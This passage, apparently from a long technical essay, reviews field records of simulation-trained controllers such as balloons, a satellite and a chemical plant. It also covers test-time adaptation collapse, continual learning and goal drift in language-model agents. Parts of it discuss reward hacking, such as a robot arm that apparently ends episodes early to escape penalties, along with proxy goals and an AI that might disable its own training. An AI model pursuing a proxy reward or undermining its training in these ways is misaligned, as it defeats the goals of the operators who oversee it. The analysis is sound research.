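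For this reason the designers should keep at least one cause of dryness out of training, such as the draught from a broken pane, and use it only in the separating trials. If the robot passes with heaters, lamps and leaks but drives past the dry plants by the broken pane, it has learned a list of causes rather than what a dry plant looks like. The designers then add the draught to the training set and need a new cause to hold back for the next test.

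## Judging the record of simulation-trained controllers in the field

Before leaving the greenhouse robot alone for a year, its designers would want to know how similar machines have fared. Engineers have put simulation-trained policies in charge of balloons, a satellite, heating systems and part of a chemical plant, and most of the published results are good. But a good result may come from a short run, mild conditions or people who stepped in, and it may reveal little about the policy's goal. Four questions help in reading any such report:

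1. How long did the policy run without a change to its weights?
2. How far did conditions move from those in training?
3. Who could intervene, and how often did they?
4. Did any situation separate the intended goal from a proxy?

### Balloons over the Pacific

Loon was a company that provided internet access from high-altitude balloons until it closed in 2021. Its balloons could only go up or down, so they steered by moving into a layer of wind that blew in a useful direction. This is hard because forecasts are often wrong, and a balloon measures the wind only where it is and where it has just been. Candido (2020), in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes how Loon and Google trained a neural network to choose the altitude over tens of millions of simulated flight hours. The reward was mostly a matter of distance. Schuler, Prasad and colleagues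 (2025), in *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the distance part as

r(Δ) = 1 if Δ < 50 km

r(Δ) = c · 2^(−(Δ − 50)/τ) otherwise

where Δ is the distance to the target in kilometres, c is the reward just outside the 50-kilometre circle, and τ is the distance over which the reward halves.

In July 2019, Loon flew a balloon with the learned controller over Peru, near another that used StationSeeker, the company's earlier hand-designed controller. The first balloon stayed closer to its target, and neither needed human intervention. A later version of the policy steered balloons over the Pacific for 39 days and nearly 3,000 flight hours, an average of about three balloons in the air at a time. It kept them within range of the target more often than StationSeeker did, and used less power. StationSeeker tended to rush towards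 the target, fly past it and turn back, while the learned controller approached slowly and then drifted.

Candido gives no percentages for the Pacific test. AI Business, a trade news site, quotes figures from the team's paper in *Nature* that put the learned controller within 50 kilometres of the target 55.1% of the time, compared with 40.5% for StationSeeker, a difference of about three and a half hours a day. The site does not link these figures to the Pacific flights.

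The Pacific test lasted less than a season, and Loon ran it where StationSeeker already performed superbly. The policy was therefore compared with a strong controller, but the winds were probably helpful and might have been harder elsewhere. Schuler and colleagues trained policies in simulation for a different kind of balloon, and those trained on one region's winds did much worse in another region. One of the Pacific balloons set Loon's record of 312 days aloft, but Candido does not say how much of that flight the policy steered.

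Loon's engineers could also replace the policy without touching a balloon, because it ran on the ground in the company's fleet control system, inside a layer of safety checks.

### A satellite, fifteen minutes at a time

The record from space is more recent and much shorter. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*, trained a policy entirely in simulation to turn InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite, towards a commanded direction. The satellite carries three motorized wheels, and when one speeds up, the body turns the other way. Once a second, the policy receives the remaining pointing error and readings such as the turning rate and wheel speeds, then sets the torque on each wheel. In training, the simulator varied the satellite's resistance to turning by up to 15% per axis, as well as its orbit and sensor noise.

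The policy first flew on 30 October 2025, during a nine-minute pass over the ground station. It brought the satellite within one degree of the target on every axis in 114 seconds and held it there for the remaining 276 seconds of the recording. The team then fine-tuned the policy in simulation to respect new limits on turning speed. In December the new version performed one sequence of seven manoeuvres and another of six. It settled within one degree every time, taking 44 to 124 seconds, on average nearly twice as long as in simulation. InnoCube's ordinary controller is not a very fair comparison, because its designers had tuned it for a mission that only needed accuracy to within 17 degrees. It met the one-degree standard in 5 of 13 comparable manoeuvres.

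The wheels had faults that the simulator did not include. After start-up, a wheel could fail to respond to commands for up to 20 seconds. On 8 December one wheel also stopped responding for several seconds, twice in a row. The policy could not hold the target until the wheel recovered, but then settled normally. This is good evidence that a frozen policy can cope with unexpected hardware faults, at least brief ones.

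Each session lasted at most 15 minutes, for safety and to save power. Operators ran the first tests live, and later sessions followed a stored list of commands without supervision. A separate program, the Safety Cage, was set to switch the policy off if the satellite turned too fast, but it never had to. The University of Würzburg's *World Premiere in Space* (2025) presents the flight as a step towards deep-space missions in which people cannot intervene. It may be, but a year-long deployment would last about 35,000 times as long as one of these sessions.

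### Weeks in buildings, years in a chemical plant

Longer runs have taken place on the ground. Heating and cooling suit such policies because buildings respond slowly and thermometers are cheap. But in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues could find only 43 days of earlier peer-reviewed tests of reinforcement learning in homes. The three simulator-trained policies in those tests ran for 5, 5 and 30 days.

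*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues, 2026) adds a later 13-day test in an occupied house in Madrid, from 24 March to 5 April 2026. Every half hour, the policy set the temperature of the water from the heat pump and the position of each underfloor valve, making about 600 decisions in total. The sun sometimes made rooms too warm even though their valves were already shut. No heating controller could have done better at those moments, so the excess warmth does not count as regret in the sense used here. The test did not cover the coldest months.

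The policy did no learning in the house, but the team changed its training because of what they found there. The real sensors did not provide two readings that the simulator had, so the team retrained the policy without them. Outdoor humidity and sunlight also differed from the simulated values, and moisture from showers spread through open bathroom doors. The team revised the simulator to account for both problems, and found that correcting the outdoor weather improved performance in the house. These were sensible changes, but they depended on people noticing errors in the field and correcting them. A greenhouse robot that nobody could reach would have had to keep running without the two missing readings.

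Silvestri and colleagues trained a policy in simulation, using a fairly simple thermal model fitted to measurements from a real building, and then ran it in that building through a two-month cooling season. According to the 2026 review *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, the policy improved temperature control by 68% over the best rule-based controller without using more energy. The review does not give the number of interventions.

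The longest record comes from a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where a policy controls two valves on a distillation column that separates butadiene from similar substances. Operators used to adjust the valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Yokogawa, which supplied the policy, trained it on a simulated plant and ran it on the real one for 35 days (Yokogawa 2022). The company later reported almost a year of stable control, during which the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C and the column used 40% less steam than under manual control (Yokogawa 2023). A manager at ENEOS Materials, which owns the plant, said that by 2026 the system had been in routine use for more than four years without model-related problems (*How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, Control Global).

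This record is impressive, but it covers more than one version of the policy. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes a new version that started in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown, and mentions continuing work to refine it. The company's 2023 announcement emphasizes that the same model stayed in use after changes made during a shutdown. Both could be true if they refer to different shutdowns. All of these accounts come from the supplier or coverage it sponsored, and none lists the versions or when they changed.

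Walking robots have much shorter records, and a person could walk either of the two routes described here in under an hour. *SOLO* (2026) describes a humanoid that walked 1.5 kilometres over stairs, slopes and grass without a reset or physical help. In *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W* (2026), a robot with wheels on its legs covered about 2.8 kilometres, after the team found that rolling overheated its hip joints.

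### Two robots built to the same design

Hardware wears over long runs, and one recent experiment suggests that even small physical differences can hurt a policy. Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Atari*, built a robot that plays Atari games by moving a real joystick while a camera watches the screen. They let policies learn six games on the robot, for six hours each. When tested afterward, the saved policies did worse in all six games on a second, identically built robot than on the original. In Pong, the paddle moved the right way but consistently missed the ball narrowly, which looks like a loss of skill with the goal intact.

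These policies learned on a real robot, not in simulation, so the result shows how sensitive a policy can be to tiny physical differences but does not measure the sim-to-real gap. Javed and colleagues point out that simulation can introduce larger mismatches. But a policy trained on thousands of varied simulated bodies might handle a second robot better than one trained only on the first. Nobody has yet run that comparison on this platform. When the policies kept learning on the second robot, they improved in both games the team tried, though they had a reward to learn from.

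### What "no human intervention" leaves out

None of these accounts of runs lasting weeks or months gives a full count of interventions. The closest they come is claiming zero interventions over a limited period, such as Loon's Peru test or the 35 days at Yokkaichi. Control Global reports no manual takeover at Yokkaichi, but Yokogawa says that "basically, no human intervention was required", which could allow for minor interventions.

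Even a true zero is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that takeovers occur at random, at a constant rate of r per day. The chance of seeing none in 35 days is then

e^(−35r)

A policy that needs 20 takeovers a year (r of about 0.055 per day) has about a 15% chance of running 35 days without one. The chance falls to 5% only at about 31 takeovers a year. A clean 35 days therefore makes weekly takeovers very unlikely, but it cannot show that the policy would manage a year alone, especially since the takeover rate may rise as parts wear.

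Counting only takeovers also misses much of what people do. During the 35 days, operators at Yokkaichi phoned a manager several times to ask whether they could stop the policy, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Before that, they had spent six months reviewing its recommendations and manually entering the ones they accepted. The number they rejected, and their reasons, would be very informative about the policy's skill and goals, but no published account gives them. In the Madrid house, the occupants could adjust the heating themselves. Manjavacas and colleagues say these adjustments made it hard to isolate the policy's effects, but do not report how many there were.

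A run with "no intervention" can still include constant guidance, in which case it doesn't count as unattended. The humanoid in *SOLO* walked without physical help, but a person steered it with a joystick the whole way. Javed and colleagues ran about 145 hours of learning without human intervention, but the policies received a reward signal throughout.

Mulayim and colleagues set a better example in their own month-long test. Their policy learned from a house's past data rather than a simulator, so it isn't part of this record, but they counted three reports of discomfort from the occupants and said when each occurred. A log for the greenhouse robot should go further and record every takeover, restart, repair, changed setting and software update, with the date and the reason. The reason shows whether someone was making a repair, such as reconnecting a valve to the Wi-Fi, or giving corrective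 feedback, such as overriding a working valve because it is flooding the wrong plant.

### Did any of these runs test the goal?

Some field tests ruled out very crude proxies. In LeLaR's sequence of seven manoeuvres, the first began from wherever the satellite was pointing, and each of the other six turned it a further 120 degrees. A policy that had learned to face one fixed direction in space would have failed most of them. Loon stationed balloons at several places around the world, so its controller had not just learned to seek one spot on the map. These results came from ordinary testing, and no team set out to look for a learned proxy.

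The Madrid house shows how easily a long and successful test can miss a proxy goal. The policy received each room's requested temperature as an input, but the requests stayed constant throughout the simulation that the team analysed, and they had hardly any influence on the policy's actions. The occupants also kept their preferred ranges constant for most of the real test, so "keep each room at its requested temperature" and "keep each room at its usual temperature" called for nearly the same actions all along. Asking for a much cooler bedroom for a few days would have separated the two goals, but another month of steady temperatures would not have. The analysis doesn't show that the policy had learned the second goal, since an input that never changes can't show much influence, and a similar policy coped with changing requests in the team's earlier simulations.

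At Yokkaichi, the policy had to keep the liquid level steady, and the plant also had to produce butadiene it could sell. Product checks could therefore expose a policy that kept the level perfectly steady but ruined the separation, which a test that scored only the level would miss. However, these checks covered only the conditions that happened to arise, and none of the accounts describes a trial in which a steady level and a good product required different valve settings.

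The clearest conflict between two aims, saving energy and keeping occupants comfortable, was in the house that Mulayim and colleagues studied. Their policy used 20.9% less heating energy than a constant thermostat setting, but it also kept the house cooler, and the occupants complained. An operator who saw only the energy meter would have called the month a success. The complaints alone don't establish that the policy had the wrong goal, because a poor model of the house or a badly weighted reward could have had the same effect. But they show why someone has to measure what the designers care about separately from what the policy is good at.

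These cases support a fairly confident conclusion that simulation-trained policies have the skill to work on real machines, cope with some faults and changes that their simulators lacked, and keep working for days or weeks. The plant's record suggests that they can keep working for years where engineers stay in charge. The cases provide much less evidence about the goals the policies learned, because the intended goals were simple and the designers wrote them almost directly into the reward. CoinRun agents also looked entirely successful as long as the coin stayed at the end of the level.

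### Choosing goals that are hard to get wrong

An engineer might argue that the lack of goal failures in the field is a result of good design, not weak testing. On this view, if a goal is narrow and a sensor can measure it, the policy has little room to learn a proxy, and designers don't need a theory of what goal it has learned. LeLaR's policy receives the pointing error directly, so training gives it no incentive to favour one part of the sky. ENEOS Materials looked for a process with a clear control objective and useful data, and kept conventional controllers where they already worked well.

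Much of this is right, and OpenAI's robot hand received its goal in the same way. The greenhouse team could put a moisture sensor in every pot and give the policy the difference between each reading and the right level for that species. The south window would then add little information about which plants need water. The few hundred sensors required may cost less than a year of watering the wrong bench.

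But a controller can fail at its purpose while its measured error stays small. In the LeLaR tests, the satellite worked out its direction by adding up the turning rates from its gyroscope, with no outside reference such as the stars. Suppose the gyroscope reads too high by a steady 0.01 degrees per second, which is less than the typical error in the simulator's noise model. A policy that holds the measured error at zero would then turn the real satellite by 9 degrees in 15 minutes, while the recorded error stayed below one degree. Djebko and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only to have measured relative control, and 9 degrees would not have mattered for InnoCube's mission. Over a year, though, such an uncorrected error would make the commanded direction meaningless. Similarly, if a moisture sensor slowly corrodes, a controller watering a plant could keep the reading on target while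 the soil becomes too wet or too dry.

Simple rewards can also have loopholes. When Djebko and colleagues added a penalty for turning too fast, they also penalized abrupt changes in wheel torque to prevent reward hacking (earning reward in a way the designers did not want). They could foresee that problem in a task with three wheels and one target, but such problems would be harder to foresee in a greenhouse, where a plant can have the right soil moisture and still be dying of mildew.

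A narrow goal therefore makes a learned proxy less likely, but it leaves the designers responsible for whatever the goal omits. In the field cases, people were usually present to notice the omissions. The table lists the answers to the four questions for each case.

| Case | Length of run | Change from training | Who could intervene | Was the goal separated from a proxy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loon balloons, Pacific | 39 days | Real winds at one site, for less than a season | Engineers on the ground; no count | Only from seeking one fixed place, through use at other sites |
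| LeLaR satellite | At most 15 minutes per session | Wheels that ignored commands | Operators between sessions; automatic cut-off, never triggered | Only from facing one fixed direction |
| House in Madrid | 13 days | Strong sun, different humidity; no cold weather | Occupants and developers; no count | No; requested temperatures mostly constant |
| Building cooled by Silvestri and colleagues' policy | Two months | One real cooling season | No count in the review | None reported |
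| Yokkaichi plant | 35 days, then over four years with at least one new version | Temperature range of 40 °C, varying raw material, maintenance | Operators throughout; no takeover in 35 days, no later count | Partly, through checks on the product |
| Humanoid | 1.5 km | Outdoor stairs, slopes and grass | A person steering throughout | No; the person chose the direction |
| Legged-wheeled robot | 2.8 km | Pavements, a park and stairs | No count | No; the learned policy handled only movement |
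| Physical Atari (not trained in simulation) | Six hours of learning, then tests | A second, identically built robot | No human intervention in 145 hours of learning, but constant reward | No |

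## Choosing whether the policy keeps learning after release

Most of the policies in the field record ran with frozen weights, and when one fell short, engineers trained a better version and installed it. Nobody can do this during an unattended run, so the greenhouse team must decide before launch whether to let the robot's weights keep changing. A policy that keeps learning might cope with a clogging valve or a yellowing lens. It might also lose existing skills, or get steadily better at pursuing the wrong goal.

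### Three options and the signals they need

Freezing the weights requires no training signal after release and prevents bad updates from damaging the policy. But flaws in the weights can't be corrected either, so throughout deployment the robot has to rely on what it learned in simulation and any adjustments it can make using its memory.

Updating the weights on unlabelled data requires only the images the camera already collects. It can repair perception, for instance when a yellowing lens changes how leaves look, but it can also entrench errors, because the images don't show which plants the network has misjudged. It does little for a clogged valve, which requires a different action rather than better recognition.

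Updating the policy on a reward measured by the machine's own sensors can correct its actions as well as its perception. For example, the robot could learn from soil sensors that the valve now has to stay open longer. This option requires sensors that still work and a reward that still reflects what the designers want. It can also do the most damage, because it can change anything about the policy, including its goal.

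### How a model's errors become its training targets

Test-time adaptation means updating a deployed model on unlabelled incoming data. Researchers have studied it mainly in image classifiers, so their results apply more to how a robot recognizes a dry plant than to what it does next.

A popular method called TENT minimizes entropy, which measures how undecided a prediction is. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, give its loss for a batch of B images and C classes as

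L = −(1/B) Σ_i Σ_c p(c | x_i) ln p(c | x_i)

where p(c | x_i) is the probability that the network gives to class c for image x_i. The loss is lowest when every prediction puts all its weight on one class. TENT reduces it by adjusting the scales and shifts in the network's normalization layers, which keep internal values within a standard range.

The correct answer doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose that in winter light the greenhouse robot's network gives a dry plant a 60% chance of being moist. The entropy of that prediction is 0.67. Raising the probability of "moist" to 90% would lower the entropy to 0.33, so the update moves the prediction in that direction, even though the error measured against the truth, −ln p(dry), would grow from 0.92 to 2.30. Other methods use pseudo-labels, which means they train the network on its own most likely class as if a person had supplied that label.

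Over many updates, the errors can feed on themselves:

1. The light changes, and the network labels some dry plants "moist".
2. The update treats these labels as correct and makes the network more confident in them.
3. All the images share the same weights, so the change tips some similar plants from "dry" to "moist" as well.
4. The altered network labels the next batch, with more errors than before, and the next update trains on those.

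The end state is model collapse, in which the network assigns nearly every input to a few classes. In the greenhouse, the network would classify every plant as moist, and the robot would stop watering.

The same process can also help, since sharpening a batch of mostly correct predictions may correct some of the wrong ones. Guha Majumdar and Saha tested TENT on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage at five levels of severity. It raised accuracy by 13.3 percentage points on average, and from 27% to 67% in the hardest of the 75 conditions. It did worse than the unadapted network in six conditions. These were mild changes, such as light fog or slightly altered brightness, where the unadapted network was already at least 90% accurate.

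A simpler method recalculates the averages in the normalization layers from each new batch and leaves the trained weights alone. It raised accuracy by 12.2 points, so most of the gain didn't come from learning. It carries nothing over from one batch to the next, so errors can't build up. But it needs varied batches, which a robot won't get if it photographs the same bench for an hour.

### Why the long-run results seem to conflict

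Guha Majumdar and Saha also ran TENT over 256 consecutive batches without a reset and found no sign of collapse. Accuracy on one kind of noise rose from 74.4% the first time it appeared to 76.4% the second. But Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, report that TENT averaged 20.1% accuracy on a stream that repeated CIFAR-10-C 20 times, compared with 56.5% for the network without adaptation.

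The length of the stream probably explains most of this difference. Both teams used the same benchmark, and their unadapted networks were equally accurate at the highest severity. Twenty passes through the full set is about 47,000 batches of 64 images, more than 180 times the 256 in the shorter stream. If a robot updated its network once a minute, 256 updates would take a little over four hours and 47,000 would take about a month. Guha Majumdar and Saha limit their conclusion to the stream length they tested.

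The size of the shift also matters, because it determines how many of the first self-generated labels are wrong. Much of the long-run research uses the CCC benchmark, in which one kind of image damage gradually fades into another over 7.5 million images. *Adaptive and Balanced Re-initialization for Long-timescale Continual Test-time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that TENT scored 3.9% on CCC's easiest level, where the unadapted network scored 34.1%. On the hardest level, the unadapted network gets about 1.5% right, so nearly every label is wrong from the start.

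The remaining factor is the method. EATA, which skips uncertain predictions and penalizes large changes to the weights, scored 48.2% on the easiest level in the same comparison. Recalculating the normalization averages without any learning scored 42.6%. But results for a single method can vary a lot between laboratories. On the hardest level, Wang and colleagues report 8.7% for EATA, while Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) report 0.8% in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*.

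None of these studies tested anything close to 525,600 updates, the number a policy would receive in a year if it updated every minute. The team could avoid this problem by updating the policy once a day, or 365 times a year, but it would then react to changes more slowly.

### Slow teachers, fixed teachers and partial resets

One way to restrain the feedback loop is to have a second copy of the network, called the teacher, supply the labels. The student trains on them, and after each update the teacher moves slightly towards the student:

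θ_teacher ← β · θ_teacher + (1 − β) · θ_student

Sójka and colleagues show why setting β to 0.999, a common choice, only delays collapse. After n updates, the original weights make up a share βⁿ of the teacher, and the rest comes from past students, including their errors.

A rough calculation fits their results well. One pass through their version of ImageNet-C, a larger benchmark of damaged photographs, takes about 1,170 updates if it has the usual 5,000 images for each of 15 kinds of damage. With β = 0.999, the original share falls to about 10% after two passes, and accuracy began to drop after the second or third. With β = 0.9999, the original share takes 20 passes to fall to about 10%, and at that point the slower teacher was still doing better than one that never changed. After 100 passes, its original share was almost zero and it did much worse.

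Setting β to 1 keeps the teacher fixed. In one experiment, this raised average accuracy over 20 passes from 7.9% with a moving teacher to 31.3%, compared with 18.0% for the unadapted network. The student can outperform its teacher because the two networks process differently altered versions of each image and training pushes them to agree. The teacher still makes mistakes, but they don't accumulate. Across 40 combinations of method, benchmark and batch size, accuracy was at least a percentage point below the unadapted network's in 21 with moving teachers and in three with fixed teachers.

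A fixed teacher also limits the student's accuracy. The best method on the long ImageNet-C stream scored 52.8% with a moving teacher and 35.4% with a fixed one. But the moving version was misclassifying more and more of the images that the original network had got right, so its lead might not have lasted. Giving up some accuracy to avoid a collapse seems worthwhile for a robot that nobody can reach.

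Lim and colleagues let the network change freely, but restore part of it when its predictions start to crowd into a few classes. They average the network's outputs over a batch, convert the result to probabilities p̂, and compute

C = Σ_c p̂_c ln p̂_c

which rises towards zero as the predictions narrow. When C exceeds its own running average, the program restores the original weights in the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin. The larger the excess, the more layers it restores.

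On the hardest level of CCC, a strong adaptation method scored 12.5% without resets, 15.4% with full resets at fixed intervals, and 22.2% with selective resets and some smaller refinements. Both the timing and the selectivity of the resets contributed. In a test on part of the benchmark, the complete method averaged 21.4% on the hardest level, compared with 17.2% when the timing was fixed and 16.0% when every layer was reset.

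The warning sign in Wang and colleagues' 2026 paper is instead a sharp rise in the number of images whose predicted class changes from one update to the next. Resetting just after such a rise preserved accuracy, while full resets at four arbitrary times did no better than never resetting.

These alarms could go off falsely in a greenhouse. In a heatwave, nearly every plant may really be dry, so correct predictions would fall mostly into one class. Lim and colleagues found that unnecessary resets improved long-run accuracy in one of their tests. This is reassuring if the original weights still work reasonably well, but they may not by December, when the lens is worn.

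### Forgetting old skills and losing the ability to learn

Learning indefinitely would still be risky even with perfect labels, because training on new data can overwrite the weights that supported an older skill. This is called catastrophic forgetting. For example, a greenhouse robot that keeps learning from June to November might lose what it learned in simulation about winter light before it needs that knowledge in December.

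Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn. Dohare and colleagues demonstrated it in *Nature* in 2024 by training networks on long sequences of tasks with standard methods. The networks gradually became no better at learning than shallow networks. Continually reinitializing a small fraction of the least-used units prevented the decline.

*Maintain Plasticity in Long-timescale Continual Test-time Adaptation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same effect in classifiers that adapt without labels. In one example, accuracy dropped sharply after about 60,000 steps, and the gap between a network with periodic resets and one without kept widening. However, the paper measures plasticity by accuracy. A network that can no longer learn and a network that has learned thousands of wrong labels would both have low accuracy, so it's unclear how much of the decline was a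 loss of plasticity.

The remedies for forgetting and for loss of plasticity conflict. Holding weights near their old values protects old skills but slows new learning, while reinitializing them restores the ability to learn but may erase a skill. Neither problem arises if the policy is frozen.

### Continued learning on real robots

Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, tried to limit forgetting on an industrial robot arm. They trained a policy in a randomized simulator and estimated how much each of its weights mattered there. During further learning on the real arm, they added a penalty

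(λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ_i,sim)²

where θ_i,sim is a weight's value after simulation, F_i is its estimated importance, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Weights that mattered in simulation are therefore costly to move, while the others can adapt.

The arm practised reaching four targets, one at a time. Without the penalty, it improved on the current target but did worse on the other three. Only the version with both the penalty and a separate limit on safety violations had a higher total score over all four targets than the frozen policy. In a harder grasping task, the same method raised success on the real arm from 20% to 60%, although these figures come from only five training runs.

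The method assumes that changes on the real robot stay within the simulator's randomized ranges. Josifovski and colleagues say that it can't yet detect when they don't, so a year of wear could take the robot outside those ranges unnoticed.

Continued learning can also be unstable. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 training runs on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a small race car. Each robot started with a policy trained in simulation, and simply continuing to train that policy on the real robot could destroy skills it already had.

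As and colleagues trace this to the critic, whose estimates of future reward come from the simulator and are sometimes too high for the real robot. Training shifts the policy towards the overrated actions, which lead to situations where the estimates are even less reliable. The error can therefore grow from one episode to the next. They bound the distortion that it causes in a single policy update by

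β · c · q^M · ‖e‖

where e is the critic's error, β is the size of the policy's learning step, c measures how strongly the critic affects that step, and M is the number of critic updates before each policy update. Each critic update multiplies the error by a factor q below 1. If q is 0.9, one critic update leaves 90% of the error and 20 leave about 12%.

The remedy is to update the policy only once for every 20 critic updates, in smaller steps, and to keep older data in the training mix. At first the arm often failed to grasp a cube, but after about ten minutes of training it almost always succeeded. None of the three robots improved when the policy and critic had the same update frequency and step size.

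This is good evidence that a simulation-trained policy can keep learning on real hardware without losing its skill. But the runs were short, and a person reset the robot between episodes and monitored its safety. The robot also always had a reward to learn from, as in the Physical Atari experiments.

### What continued learning does to the goal

If a policy has a proxy goal, freezing its weights keeps that goal at its original strength. Further learning can weaken or strengthen the goal, depending on the training signal.

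Unlabelled data contains no information about what the designers want. If the greenhouse robot's network learned to recognize "dry" plants by their nearness to the south window, its self-generated labels will repeat that mistake, and training on them will reinforce it. The safeguards against collapse don't correct this. A fixed teacher and a reset both preserve the original goal, good or bad. The alarm may never go off, because the predictions of a robot that reliably confuses "by the window" with "dry" won't necessarily crowd into one class.

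A self-measured reward can itself be a proxy. Suppose that the only moisture sensors are on the south bench, and the robot earns a point whenever one of them registers wetter soil. It has to choose repeatedly between a dry plant on the north bench and a moist one on the south bench, and at launch it picks the southern one with probability p = 0.6. A standard policy-gradient update raises the log-odds of that choice, ln(p/(1 − p)), by

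η · p(1 − p) · (r_south − r_north)

where η is the step size. With η = 1, r_south = 1, r_north = 0 and one update a night, the robot picks the southern plant about 96% of the time after 30 nights. Its measured reward rises throughout, so its log would show a month of steady improvement. A frozen policy would have stayed at 60%.

Josifovski and colleagues observed a related failure on their real arm. When the arm continued learning from the reward alone, its reward improved slightly, but it sped up, overshot its targets and hit its safety limits, and further training did not fix this. The reward at each step was minus the distance to the target, and reaching a joint limit ended the episode. Ending the episode early may have increased the total reward because it also ended the penalties. The arm learned to stay within its limits only when the researchers also trained it on a separate measure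 of safety violations.

Learning from reward could, however, correct a wrong goal after release, which a frozen policy could never do. If the robot had an accurate sensor in every pot, it would earn a point for watering a dry northern plant but not for watering a moist southern one. A robot released with the south-window goal could then unlearn it, provided it tried the north bench often enough to discover the reward there. But such sensors, like an accurate onboard reward model, would supply corrective feedback, so the run would no longer count as unattended.

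### A correct reward that comes too late

An agent that keeps learning from an accurate reward can still fail if it learns to avoid a mistake only after the damage is done. Shah and colleagues demonstrate this in Tree Gridworld, where an agent earns reward for chopping down trees. New trees grow faster when more trees are standing, so the best policy is to hold back when they are scarce. The agent learns throughout, with no separate training phase or resets.

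At first the agent moves at random and rarely fells a tree, so the world usually contains about ten trees. Any improvement in its chopping earns more reward. It is still too unskilled to cause a shortage, so learning to chop sustainably and learning to chop as fast as possible require the same changes, and the reward is the same for both. Once the agent can fell trees faster than they grow back, it cuts down every tree in most copies of the environment and then gets almost no reward for a long period.

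In this version, trees regrow very slowly even from bare ground. The agent eventually learns to leave the last few trees standing, and later to chop freely only when there are seven or more. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent still chopped down every tree, and none could grow back.

It is fair to call continual learning a success in the version where trees regrow, since a simple learner has to make a mistake before it can learn from it, and this one recovered. In the other version, the agent's reward was just as accurate but came too late to be of use. A greenhouse robot could face the same problem if generous watering makes leaves look better for three weeks and then rots the roots.

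### When continued training is enough

Christiano's bound on what a run loses under continued retraining, from *low stakes alignment*, rests on splitting the total shortfall into losses from single decisions. Let U_t(y) be the value expected if the system takes action y at step t and acts exactly as intended from then on. Write y_t for its actual action and y*_t for the intended one. Taking y_t and then acting as intended is the same as reaching step t + 1 and taking the intended action there, so

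U_{t+1}(y*_{t+1}) = U_t(y_t)

The total shortfall is therefore the sum

Σ_t [U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t)]

Retraining the policy promptly keeps this sum small when no single loss is large. The policy doesn't need to start with the right goal for new situations, because it can learn what to do when they arise. If this argument applied to the greenhouse, we would have much less reason to worry about proxy goals.

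The argument holds only if no small set of decisions matters much, the training signal scores actions by U, new training soon follows new situations, and the system cannot corrupt its own training. An unattended run fails the second condition because, by definition, it has no such signal.

If the robot still retrains every night on a self-measured reward Û, the same argument applies with Û in place of U, so the policy soon comes close to the best one for Û. If Û counts only the south bench, fast and reliable training makes the robot excellent at watering that bench, while losses measured by the intended goal continue every day.

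The premise that stakes are small can also fail. In Tree Gridworld without regrowth, the single decision to fell the last tree forfeits all the wood the agent could have harvested later. Christiano also warns that individually small decisions can add up to serious harm when people don't understand what a system is doing.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) has the same limit with more advanced AI. Its argument relies on continued training to keep the error rate steady during deployment. It applies only where an unacceptable outcome would take many bad actions, because continued training doesn't give enough protection when a few could cause one. According to the sketch, developers may also need evidence that the system won't disable its own training.

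### Matching the choice to the deployment

The team can let one part of the robot keep learning and freeze another. A flow meter can reliably show that the valve delivers less water than the robot requested, but not which plant needs water. The team could therefore let the robot learn valve timings from the meter, within fixed limits, and freeze the network that chooses the plants. This would correct how much water the robot delivers without changing how it chooses plants. But if the robot has the wrong goal, it would also deliver water more accurately to the wrong plants.

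The table applies the same reasoning more generally. It is a judgement based on the evidence above, and nobody has tested it as a whole. "Slow" means the policy can collect enough new data and retrain before conditions change again.

| Best signal on board | Speed of change | Can mistakes be undone? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled data; original network still mostly right | Slow | Yes | Adapt perception only, with a fixed teacher, infrequent updates and a stored copy of the original weights |
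| Unlabelled data; original network still mostly right | Slow | No | Freeze the weights; recalculate normalization averages if tests on varied batches support it |
| Unlabelled data; original network often wrong | Any | Either | Freeze the weights, and don't count on adaptation to rescue the policy |
| Reliable measure of one skill, such as water flow | Slow | Yes, within fixed limits | Let that skill adjust within the limits and freeze the choice of target |
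| Self-measured reward that may be a proxy | Any | Either | Don't train on it; use it only to raise an alarm |
| Reward checked in distinguishing situations, from sensors that stay accurate | Slow | Yes | Keep learning, with small policy steps, a penalty for moving important weights and separate safety limits |
| Reward checked in distinguishing situations, from sensors that stay accurate | Slow | No | Freeze the weights on the robot; learn only where a mistake does no lasting harm, such as in a simulator |
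| Any reward | Faster than retraining | Either | Freeze the weights and rely on memory trained on similar changes |

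## Testing language-model agents for goal drift

Language-model agents are the clearest example of a frozen policy whose behaviour can change as its memory grows. The language model repeatedly reads a text, called the context, and chooses an action such as a search or a purchase. The result is added to the context before the model reads it again. The context usually begins with a system prompt, in which the operator states the goal. After weeks of work, that statement may be one paragraph among hundreds of pages of messages, notes and records of the agent's own actions.

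Developers also train many of these agents partly in simulated task environments. AgentGen, for example, generates artificial environments, sets planning tasks in them and trains a model on those tasks. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) includes AgentGen among the agents it tests. These agents therefore raise the same question as the greenhouse robot, with the added risk of goal drift, an agent's gradual departure during use from the goal its operator gave it.

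### A fund manager under pressure

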